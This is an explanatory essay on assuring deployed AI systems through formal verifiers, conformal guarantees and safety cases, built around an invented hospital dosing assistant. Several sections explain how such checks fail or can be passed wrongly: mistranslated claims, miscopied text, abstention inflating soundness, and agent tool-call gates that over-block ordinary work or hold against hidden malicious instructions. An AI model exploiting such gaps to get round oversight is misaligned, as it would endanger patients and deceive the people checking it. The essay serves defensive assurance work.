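# Combining machine-checkable verifiers, conformal guarantees and safety cases to assure deployed AI systems

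## Three kinds of assurance and the questions they answer

In engineering, assurance means giving people good reason to rely on a system, in a form that people outside the development team can inspect. Deployed AI systems need it because a language model can state a falsehood as confidently as a truth. Three methods are available. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a single claim or action by checking it against a formal rule. A conformal guarantee is a statistical bound on how often a procedure's outputs miss the correct answer, calculated from examples with known answers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

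The three kinds of assurance developed separately. The safety case is the oldest. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. By the early 2000s British railways and military aircraft also operated under safety cases, with mixed results that Haddon-Cave (2017) describes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, drawing on his own inquiry into an aircraft loss. Since 2024 the developers of the most capable AI models have adopted the term, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written it into their safety policies. The idea of attaching a machine-checkable proof to something an untrusted party supplies goes back to Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They wanted the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system, to run untrusted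 code safely, so they had the supplier include a formal proof of safety with the code. The kernel checked the proof once, in one to three milliseconds, and then ran the code at full speed. They called the result proof-carrying code. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, partly from ideas about random sequences that Vovk had studied under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Glenn Shafer came up with the name in December 2003, according to the history in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

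### A dosing assistant on a ward

As an example, a hospital assistant built on a language model answers questions about doses from doctors and nurses. It checks the formulary (the hospital's reference book of medicines and their doses), replies in a sentence or two, and drafts an order for a prescriber to sign. One formulary entry, invented for illustration, sets a limit of 5 mg per kilogram of body weight per day for adults, and half that for patients whose creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) is below 30 ml per minute. A doctor asks about a patient who weighs 60 kg and has a clearance of 80 ml per minute. The assistant replies that 280 mg a day is within the limit and drafts the order.

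The hospital's chief pharmacist, deciding whether to allow this, has three questions. The first is whether the claim about 280 mg follows from the rule book, which a verifier can check for that single output. The second is how often the released answers are wrong. A conformal guarantee addresses this over a long run of outputs, but not for any particular one. The third is why the whole arrangement is acceptable on this ward. The safety case addresses this for the system in its setting, and the system here includes the patient record, the staff and the habits of the night shift as well as the model.

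### Does this claim follow from the rule book?

A verifier needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what must hold. For the invented entry, the specification is *d* ≤ 5*w* if *c* ≥ 30, and *d* ≤ 2.5*w* otherwise, where *d* is the daily dose in milligrams, *w* is the weight in kilograms and *c* is the clearance. The limit for the patient in question is 300 mg, so the verifier accepts the draft's dose of 280 mg and would reject 320 mg. If the clearance had been 25, the limit would have been 150 mg and the verifier would have rejected the draft.

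The verdict doesn't depend on how the model arrived at 280. It may have reasoned well, guessed, or copied the number from another patient's chart. Proof-carrying code has the same property. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the kernel detects it or the program still obeys the published policy. The hospital can also keep a certificate that records the rule, the values and the steps of the check, which an outside auditor can re-check by machine without rerunning the model. And it can put the verifier in front of the ordering system so that only drafts that pass reach the prescriber.

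The hospital still has to trust something. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the verdict to mean what it appears to mean. A patent on proof-carrying code, *Safe to execute verification of software*, presents the small size of this base as a main advantage, since a simple checking program is easier to trust than the large and unknown program it checks. But the base includes more than the checker. Necula and Lee's safety policy also contained axioms and a precondition, a statement about the state of the machine that the kernel had to make true before the foreign code started. On the ward, the precondition is that the record holds the right weight in kilograms. If a nurse enters 132, the same patient's weight in pounds, the limit rises to 660 mg and the verifier will accept more than twice the permitted dose, even though its logic is correct.

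The formula has to match the formulary's sentence, and the sentence has to be right. Suppose a misprint turned an intended 0.5 mg per kilogram into 5. The patient's true limit is then 30 mg, and the draft order is more than nine times that limit, but its certificate passes every re-check because 280 mg is below the misprinted limit of 300 mg. Chemist and Druggist's *New BNF's authors defend errors* reported a "small number of dose errors" in newly issued editions of the British National Formulary and its companion for children; the publishers replied that few of them were clinically important. Correct rules can also change. An update to the children's formulary on 13 May 2026 made 21 significant changes and 2 dose changes (Pharmaceutical Press, 2026), so a specification that a hospital copied in April may have been wrong by mid-May.

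The pharmacist can't work out the assistant's error rate from the accepted claims either. The assistant also answers questions that no formula on file covers, such as whether a drug might be causing a confused patient's symptoms. The verifier can't check these answers, so the pharmacist has to count how often they are wrong.

### How often are the released answers wrong?

The hospital first assembles a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training and used to set a threshold. Here it might be 1,000 past questions from the ward, each with the correct dose determined by a pharmacist. Each candidate answer gets a score that tends to be high when the model is uncertain or wrong. The procedure then sets the threshold near, say, the 95th percentile of the correct answers' scores, with a small correction for sample size. For a new question, the assistant offers every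 dose that scores below the threshold, which may be one dose in an easy case and four in a hard one.

Coverage is the probability that this set contains the truth. When the output is running text, the procedure removes doubtful claims, and coverage is the probability that every remaining claim is true. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds for any model, however bad, and for any distribution of cases. But a bad model or an uninformative score makes the sets so large that they contain almost every dose and are useless.

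The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the future cases would not change their joint probability. Loosely, if someone shuffled tomorrow's question in among the 1,000 old ones, no statistical feature would distinguish it. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it lands among the worst 5% about 5% of the time. Paoletti (2025), in *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, notes that the method needs no other assumption, but that in practice the distribution of cases changes "more frequent than not". Moving the assistant from an adult ward to a children's ward would violate the assumption, as would a deliberate attack on the model's inputs.

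The 95% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, and it has drawn only one. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, a particular hospital's coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. A risk bound accounts for this variation by using two numbers. It states that the failure rate is at most ε, and that the procedure that produced this statement errs with probability at most δ. In simple cases, the bound doesn't require conformal methods. Suppose a pharmacist checks 59 released answers, picked at random, and finds none wrong. If the true error rate were above 5%, the probability of finding no errors would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. The hospital may therefore state a bound with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

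The error rate depends on whether it includes withheld answers. Suppose the assistant can abstain (withhold an answer it cannot certify), and that out of 1,000 answers it withholds 500 and gets 50 of the rest wrong. If a withheld answer counts as no error, the error rate is 5% across all 1,000 questions, but 10% among the answers doctors received. The pharmacist asked about released answers, so the bound should cover the error rate among those.

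Even a bound on the right rate does not show how errors are distributed among patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which group A makes up 90% of people and group B 10%. The prediction sets always contain the truth for A and never for B, so coverage is 90% as promised. Similarly, if 40 of every 1,000 questions on the ward concern dialysis patients, and the assistant gets all of those wrong and all the others right, 96% of its answers are right. A 95% guarantee then holds, but it is worthless to the dialysis patients. The hospital can ask for separate coverage in groups that it names beforehand, provided it has labelled examples from each. But when patients differ along continuous measurements such as weight, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual patient from a finite sample without further assumptions, except by giving sets too large to be useful.

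The percentage also doesn't show that the order for 280 mg follows the formulary. Whether one wrong answer in twenty is tolerable depends on how the drafts are checked. The errors are a nuisance if a pharmacist recalculates every draft, but dangerous if a tired prescriber signs whatever appears.

### Why is the whole acceptable on this ward?

That judgement belongs in the safety case. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition from the safety-engineering literature that requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". This qualification separates the safety case from the other two methods. The same assistant, with the same verifier and 95% guarantee, might be acceptable on a day ward where a pharmacist reviews each order but unacceptable in an emergency department at night.

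A safety case for the ward would start from what could go wrong. The record might hold an old weight, the formulary might have changed since the last copy, staff might stop reading the drafts, or the assistant might be down when someone needs it. For each hazard, the case would include the measures that control it and the evidence that they work. Verdicts and risk bounds serve as evidence for particular steps. Feakins and colleagues insist that work on the safety case begins with development and continues until the system is permanently switched off. They criticise much of the recent writing on advanced AI for treating the safety case as a justification that developers write just before release.

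In England, two national standards dating from 2009 already require clinical risk management from the makers of health IT systems (DCB0129) and from the organisations that use them (DCB0160). The maker hands over its safety case report, and the hospital, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, must then assess how staff will use the system in their own setting and identify the local risks. Both standards predate systems like the dosing assistant. Khozam (2025), a hospital's lead pharmacist for electronic prescribing, objects in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* that the standards assume software behaves consistently, testing reveals all its risks and deployment matches testing. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current texts do not adequately address AI, and a public consultation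 on revising them closed in September 2026. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) add in *What's Your Context* that established methods tie their argument to a specific context, and that the complexity of a general-purpose model can exceed the bounds of that context.

Many systems have no documented safety case. Of 14,848 digital health technologies in use at English NHS bodies, 70% lacked documented safety assurance and 17% had it in full, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (August 2026). Most of these technologies are presumably far simpler than a language model.

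Having a safety case doesn't prove that a system is safe either. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed shortly before, had declared it safe. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the document was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the manufacturer, and the engineers who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part in it. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire began. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety".

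A hospital could produce the same thing on a small scale. Suppose its safety case claims that prescribers catch wrong drafts, and the evidence is a trial in which a dozen pharmacists found nearly all of them. The pharmacists worked in a quiet office and knew that some drafts were wrong. The argument is complete on paper, with a test result supporting every claim, but it gives very little reason to expect the same from a single junior doctor at three in the morning. A better trial would fix this weakness, but it would still not check individual orders or measure the assistant's error rate.

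Haddon-Cave would keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He wants them to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". Under that wording, the ward's safety case would have to list a misprinted dose limit and the patients on dialysis as risks, and show what controls each of them.

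## What a machine-checked verdict proves

The ward's verifier has so far only compared a number with a limit. In practice, the dosing assistant writes sentences, such as "280 mg a day is within the limit for this patient, and it won't interact with her warfarin." Before the verifier can check that reply, software has to split it into separate claims and translate each one into the vocabulary of the rules. The verdict applies to the translation, so its value depends on how well the translation matches the sentence.

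### From a sentence to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial verifier that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers to companies whose chatbots answer questions about written policies. In the first of its two stages, before deployment, a language model reads the policy document piece by piece and writes the policy's rules in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for logic and arithmetic. It also lists the variables and what each one stands for. Human experts can then review and test the rules.

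The second stage runs on every answer. A language model turns each claim into two formulas, one for the premises P (the facts the claim takes as given) and one for the conclusion C. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then checks the two formulas against the rules M.

For the first claim in the dosing reply, P is *w* = 60, *c* = 80 and *d* = 280, and C is "the dose is within the limit". M contains the formula for the formulary entry. The solver tries to make M and P true and C false. With a clearance of 80 the limit can only be 300, so C could only be false if 280 were greater than 300. The search fails, which proves that C follows. If the reply had left out the clearance, the solver would have found one scenario where the dose is within the limit and another where it is not, and the verdict would have been undetermined. An and colleagues use seven verdicts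 in all:

| Verdict | Condition | Example from the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C | 280 mg for 60 kg and a clearance of 80 |
| Invalid | M and P entail that C is false | 320 mg for the same patient |
| Satisfiable | M and P allow C to be true or false | 280 mg for 60 kg, clearance not stated |
| Impossible | P contradicts M | "With 60 kg and a clearance of 20, her limit is 300 mg, so…" |
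| Translation ambiguous | Several translations of the claim disagree | "280 mg, repeated if needed" |
| No translation | The variables cannot express the claim | "It won't interact with her warfarin" |
| Too complex | The text or its formula exceeds a size limit | A very long reply |

The solver can find cases that a fluent answer leaves out. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can enter an invented park in the low season. A chatbot wrongly says no. Her ordinary price would be $35.75, but the policy also lets visitors buy credits at a discount. Using credits cuts her senior discount from 40% to 25%, yet 15 credits still bring the total down to $35.34. The solver found a scenario of this kind and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both approved the chatbot's answer.

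A solver is unnecessary for some claims and cannot check others. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system for reports on damaged medical devices that checks whether dates, identifiers and numbers match the source exactly. For free text, it measures how similar a statement is to the source in meaning. The system caught over 83% of the hallucinated structured details but only 72% of the fabrications in free text. The warfarin claim would get the weaker similarity check or no check at all.

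### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A verifier is sound if every claim it accepts follows from the rules, and complete if it accepts every claim that follows from them. A verifier that accepts nothing is sound, so soundness means little unless we also know how much the verifier accepts. Returning "undetermined" in doubtful cases protects soundness but reduces completeness.

For simple arithmetic like the dosing rule, solvers are both sound and complete, apart from programming errors. The steps around the solver have no such guarantee. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking a model's reasoning as it proceeds, uses the same terms for the translation of a policy into checking code. The translation is sound if the checker's output matches the rule on all inputs, and complete if every rule has a checker. A hospital needs both. If the rule about kidney function were left out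 of the specification, the verifier would correctly apply the remaining rules and accept 280 mg for a patient with a clearance of 20, whose limit is 150 mg.

The trusted base for a "valid" verdict therefore includes the program that splits the reply, as well as the formulary, its formulas, the patient's record and the solver. If that program dropped a warfarin claim, the reply would still look fully checked. The trusted base also includes the translation of each claim, which a language model produces afresh every time.

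### Translation errors

The formula for the formulary entry contains a translation error. The entry sets its limit for adults, but the formula has no variable for age. The verifier would therefore accept 90 mg a day for a five-year-old who weighs 18 kg, although the entry gives no dose for children. Adding the condition that the patient is at least 18 years old fixes this, because the formula then implies nothing about a child's dose and the verdict becomes undetermined.

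The claim can be mistranslated as well as the rule. Suppose the assistant writes "give 280 mg twice a day" and the translating model, which has a variable for the daily dose but none for frequency, records *d* = 280. The claim passes the solver's check because 280 mg is below the daily limit of 300 mg, but the patient gets 560 mg a day.

To guard against translation errors, AWS has three language models translate each claim and, by default, proceeds only if all three translations agree. The solver checks whether the translations are logically equivalent, so differences in wording don't matter. This catches an error made by only one model, but it is much less likely to catch the "twice a day" error, because all three models use the same list of variables and that list has no variable for frequency.

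Translation can also make a false claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, a test of translation into formal mathematics. The input was a deliberately wrong step, which stated that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translating model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so a proof checker will accept a proof of the false statement. An and colleagues guard against this by checking whether the premises contradict the rules before testing the conclusion. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which an AI agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to pass the compiler, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

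Acar and Goldweber (2026), also at AWS, argue in *Safe Autoformalization* that a formula can be useful without matching its sentence exactly. If the hospital uses the formula to block orders, it only has to be sufficient, meaning that every order it admits is one the formulary admits, even if it also blocks some orders the formulary allows. In their method, a language model writes several candidate formulas and a solver sorts them by strictness. Another model then moves from the strictest towards the most lax, and at each step it judges only whether the extra cases still satisfy the sentence. For the dosing rule, it would judge whether the formulary allows 5 mg per kilogram for children. A wrong no stops the search early and leaves the formula stricter than necessary, which is safe, but a wrong yes can let through an order the formulary forbids.

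Experts assessed the method on 20 security properties, and it chose a safe formula every time. Picking the most common candidate gave an unsafe formula in five cases. When the same judging model was asked about each candidate separately, without the ordering, the choice was unsafe in five cases, and the model rejected every candidate in another six. Acar and Goldweber gave a machine-checked proof that their search is safe whenever the judging model never wrongly says yes. Whether the model meets that condition has to be tested, and 20 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Among 152 further statements, manual inspection of the suspicious cases confirmed three unsafe choices.

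### What "up to 99%" counts

AWS made Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. In *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), AWS promised "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations" but did not define the percentage. Three months later, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of the technical paper, which reports "99% soundness". An and colleagues, in their version, define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong "valid" verdicts. The advertised 99% almost certainly refers to this measure, because no other fits. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of answers the system correctly sorted into valid and not valid, was 42.4%.

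The test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, 377 of them valid. The researchers made most of the others by removing, reversing or merging conditions in correct answers. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that no human had reviewed. For comparison, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the same answers directly.

| Method | Answers approved | Wrongly approved | Soundness | Share of valid answers approved |
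|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 344 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The product approved 179 answers, and 10 of them (5.6%) were wrong. A pharmacist would want to know this error rate, which is not far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 7.3%. Most of the gain in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. Keeping a random 179 of Claude's 671 approvals would leave about 13 wrong ones and raise its soundness to 99.2%.

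An and colleagues defend their measure by saying that their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of daily conversations, want to know how likely any request is to get a wrong approval. They also acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. The 5.6% depends on the mix of cases too, and a third of the test answers were bad. If only one answer in 20 were bad and the system's rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong.

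Human review of the rules seems to help. On an airline's refund policy, several person-hours of review raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. However, there were only 62 test cases, and the reviewers had used some of them while revising. The review also found that the policy offers a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim it, a question no solver could have settled. A formulary would probably need at least as much work, since An and colleagues say that numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to translate without human review.

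The verdicts also come with reasons, unlike a bare judgement from a language model. On policies from six businesses, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds when a chatbot used the solver's counterexamples to revise its rejected answers. But with repeated attempts, a verifier could in principle end up accepting a wrong answer. In a separate test with 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer, Automated Reasoning checks approved one answer after up to ten rounds, while a panel of three language-model judges approved nine.

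### When the checker gets the wrong text

The NSVIF system shows how a sound check can fail because of the components around it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the system, which tests whether a text obeys the instructions it was written to follow. A language model breaks the instructions into constraints and combines them in a formula. NSVIF writes a small program to check a constraint such as a word count, and asks a language model to check one such as a positive tone. A solver then combines the results.

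On 820 cases, with GPT-4.1 as the language model, NSVIF wrongly accepted 23 of the 429 texts that broke their instructions and wrongly rejected 18 of the 391 that followed them. When GPT-4.1 judged the texts on its own, it wrongly accepted 347. All 23 of NSVIF's false accepts happened because GPT-4.1 changed the text when passing it to the checking program, instead of copying it exactly. The program correctly found that the changed text followed the instructions, but the original text did not.

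The false rejects had more varied causes. Twelve came from wrong judgements about tone or topic. In four, the model failed to write a working checker and NSVIF fell back on the model's own judgement. In one, the model added a constraint that was not in the instructions, and the last involved the same miscopying as the false accepts. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may copy more faithfully. The hospital needn't rely on that, because ordinary software can pass the draft order to the verifier and send exactly the same draft to the pharmacy, with no language model involved in that step.

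### Proofs about code

A "valid" verdict proves that a claim follows from premises. A proof about software establishes that a program meets a specification on every input in a stated range. Neither proves that a claim is true of the world. Whether 280 mg is safe for the patient depends on her actual weight, on what the drug does in the body and on whether the formulary's editors assessed the trials correctly. People establish those things with scales, laboratories and clinical studies, and logic can only derive conclusions from the results.

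Proofs about code matter here because a verifier is a program and can have bugs. In *interwhen*, a language model writes a specification from the policy's rules and then writes the checking code in Lean, a language whose proof checker confirms that the code matches the specification. This removes the need to trust the model's coding, but the specification could still misstate the policy, since the model wrote that too.

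Such proofs used to take experts years. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) forecast that AI would make them cheap to produce, because a small, reliable proof checker rejects any invalid proof a model makes up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. By comparison, Tolmach and Klaus say that the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, rested on years of expert work on its specification.

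According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which existing tests feed data into the 123 libraries. They show that for any input under 64 MB the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. They do not rule out other kinds of bugs, and they hold only for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux environment around it. According to OpenNET, that model leaves out problems with multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and faulty hardware. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the full run of an x86 program under Linux.

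Both projects work on compiled code, which shrinks the trusted base because the proof no longer depends on the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, still calls the remaining base huge because the models of the processor and Linux both need checking. He wants people to name the properties proved instead of speaking of "formally verified software".

The project reached its scale largely because of the property it chose to prove. "Does not crash" means the same for every library, so Claude could convert existing tests into specifications. A dose calculator that never crashes can still return the wrong limit. To prove that it returns the right one, somebody has to write and check a formal statement of the right limit for each drug. The project included a few proofs of this more demanding kind. For the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, Claude could use a published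 standard as the reference. For an interpreter of part of the Python language, the team also had to test whether the specification described the Python that people use. They ran 1.7 million random programs through the interpreter and the usual implementation, with 99.95% agreement.

Language models aren't yet reliable at writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which models' specifications of real systems scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. The benchmark's team asked Claude to specify how Etcd, an open-source data store, implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the Raft paper's appendix, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

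### Gates on actions

When an AI agent acts through tools, a gate can check each call before it runs. The translation problem is smaller here than with free text, because a call to the ordering system already has fields for patient, drug and dose. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) writes the rules in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for deciding who may do what. The gate runs outside the model, so it still applies the same rules even if a malicious instruction hidden in a document misleads the agent. If the gate fails, it blocks the call.

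Rules written in English still have to be translated into Cedar. In Mondl and colleagues' method, a language model drafts the Cedar rules, a conventional program checks them for syntax errors and contradictions, and another language model judges whether they match the original text. The researchers tried this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. An earlier team had coded 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs through the gate. In one set of 300 ordinary tasks, agents tried to write to a record in 89, and the gate blocked all 89.

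A gate that refused every write would have achieved the same results, which Mondl and colleagues present as evidence of wide coverage. They did not measure whether agents could still finish their work. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each across the experiment, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. The tasks come from a benchmark with no safety policy of its own, so many of the blocked writes may have been medically correct. On a ward, staff would soon demand that such a gate be switched off, a danger Mondl and colleagues acknowledge.

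A gate works best for rules that a single call can break, such as a dose limit or a ban on backdated entries. Rules about order are harder because Cedar evaluates each request without using any record of earlier ones. For "check allergies before prescribing", another program must record that the check took place and pass that fact to Cedar, which makes that program part of the trusted base. A gate on tools also can't stop the assistant from recommending a wrong dose in conversation, since no tool call takes place.

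A gate can only block actions, so it also can't enforce a rule that an agent breaks by doing nothing. Suppose the policy requires the agent to alert a doctor when a patient's potassium is dangerously high. An agent that does nothing violates this policy without sending any call the gate could refuse. The hospital could block the discharge order until an alert is on record, but that only helps if the agent tries to discharge the patient. To guarantee the alert, the hospital needs a component that acts by itself, such as a monitor that pages the doctor when the laboratory result arrives.

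Somebody also has to confirm that the rules permit what the hospital intends. Mondl and colleagues value Cedar partly because security engineers can read it, but reading alone may be unreliable. In the hardest part of a user study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), reported in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, participants reviewing a change to an access policy were right 39% of the time. With a tool that calculated which requests the policy allowed and described them in plain language, they were right 93% of the time.

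### Valid conclusions that mislead

Even with a perfect translation and true premises, a "valid" verdict may leave the reader with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that verifiers based on logic cannot detect this. They use "sound" of a conclusion, meaning that it follows validly from true premises. Their argument runs as follows:

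1. Fact-checkers based on logic treat a claim as supported if it follows validly from verified premises.
2. A statement is misleading if it is factually correct but conveys something false or unsupported, including whatever readers would typically infer from it.
3. People regularly draw inferences that formal logic does not license.
4. Some claims therefore follow validly from true premises and still mislead, and a fact-checker of this kind will accept them.

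The main example starts from one verified fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows that tariffs for France or some other European countries will go up 10%, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. But people who hear "A or B" usually conclude that B is possible, and nothing in the verified fact supports a rise for other countries.

The argument is valid, and its premise about human inference rests on established work in psychology and linguistics. But Chan and colleagues use artificial examples and don't measure how often such sentences occur in chatbot answers or how often they mislead readers. A more natural example from the ward is "If her clearance is below 30, halve the dose," which follows from the formulary entry. Many doctors would take it to mean that the full dose is fine at a higher clearance. If another entry halves the dose for patients with liver failure, that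 conclusion could harm someone, and the verifier would have accepted the sentence that led to it.

The objection applies to some verifiers more than others. Chan and colleagues derive five misleading sentences from the tariff fact, and the published conditions for Automated Reasoning checks can be applied to them by hand. Three would be valid: the "or" sentence, a sentence that states the rise twice and so suggests two rises, and "if interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%". A fourth begins "if tariffs for France will not go up 10%", which contradicts the verified fact, so the verdict would be "impossible". The fifth says only that a rise is possible, and it would probably have no translation because SMT-LIB has no operator for possibility. The objection largely does not apply to a gate on orders, because the ordering system acts on the number 280 and draws no further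 conclusions from it.

As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list the inferences readers would probably draw from a claim. A logic-based checker would then test each inference, and the claim's score would fall for each one that doesn't follow from the verified facts. They report no trial of this, and it conflicts with another of their points. They hold that if the verified facts include "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates by 0.5%", a checker shouldn't reject the natural inference that the Fed possibly won't. But that inference doesn't follow logically, so their method would lower the score of a sentence copied word for word from the verified facts.

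A simpler option for the hospital's most common questions is to restrict the assistant to a few fixed sentence forms, such as "the maximum daily dose for this patient is 300 mg, taking kidney and liver function into account", and ask doctors and nurses beforehand what they conclude from each one.

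## What a conformal guarantee promises

A verifier cannot check the claim "it won't interact with her warfarin" if none of its rules cover drug interactions. A conformal method can still be applied, because it needs only a score for the claim and a set of past answers that a pharmacist has labelled. However, the resulting guarantee is easy to overinterpret.

### The rank argument

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, named after the step of splitting the calibration set off from the training data. Suppose the hospital has *n* labelled cases, each with a score that is high when the model did badly, and accepts a failure rate of α. It proceeds in three steps:

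1. Sort the *n* calibration scores from smallest to largest.
2. Take as the threshold the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
3. For a new question, offer every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

The offered set contains the true answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the threshold. This unknown score and the 99 known ones make 100 scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the unknown score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the threshold when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. Angelopoulos and Bates set out the general proof that coverage is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

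The size of the calibration set also limits the coverage it can support. If α is below 1/(*n* + 1), the required rank is higher than *n*. No calibration score has that rank, so the procedure must offer every possible answer. With 99 cases, the hospital can aim for at most 99% coverage. It would need 999 cases to aim for 99.9%.

### From doses to sentences

Offering a set of answers works when there are few possible answers, as with doses, but running text has too many to list. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead delete claims from a reply. They treat the reply as standing for the set of all statements that imply it, so the reply is correct exactly when the full true answer belongs to that set. Deleting a claim makes the reply vaguer and the set larger, which has the same effect as adding another dose to a list.

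In their method, a language model splits each reply into claims and another step gives each claim a confidence score. The scoring that worked best was to sample five more replies to the same question and count how many contained the claim. People then label the claims in the calibration replies as true or false. An invented calibration reply from the ward might look like this:

| Claim | Confidence score | Pharmacist's label |
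|---|---|---|
| The adult limit is 5 mg per kilogram a day | 0.97 | True |
| At 60 kg, her limit is 300 mg | 0.94 | True |
| 280 mg is within the limit | 0.91 | True |
| It won't interact with her warfarin | 0.78 | False |
| She can take it with food | 0.66 | True |

Suppose the assistant keeps only claims that score above a threshold. The lowest safe threshold for this reply is 0.78, since anything lower would let the warfarin claim through. This threshold also removes the true claim about food.

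The hospital works out the lowest safe threshold for each of its 99 calibration replies and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85. By the rank argument, a new reply's lowest safe threshold is at or below 0.85 with at least 90% probability. When it is, every claim that scores above 0.85 is true. If tomorrow's reply has the same five scores, the assistant will send the first three claims and drop the other two.

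Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4's replies to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, only about a quarter of the original replies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only about a tenth of the claims.

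As with lists of doses, a weak score doesn't break the guarantee but makes the output less useful. If the scores were random, the threshold would have to be so high that little text would remain.

"True" in the guarantee means "labelled true". Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the replies themselves, after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Others have used models as labellers. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters false claims out of image descriptions, and uses labels from GPT-5.4 for two of its three tasks. A human annotator who reviewed 372 of these claims disagreed with 14% of the labels, which is more than the 10% error rate that the method aims for.

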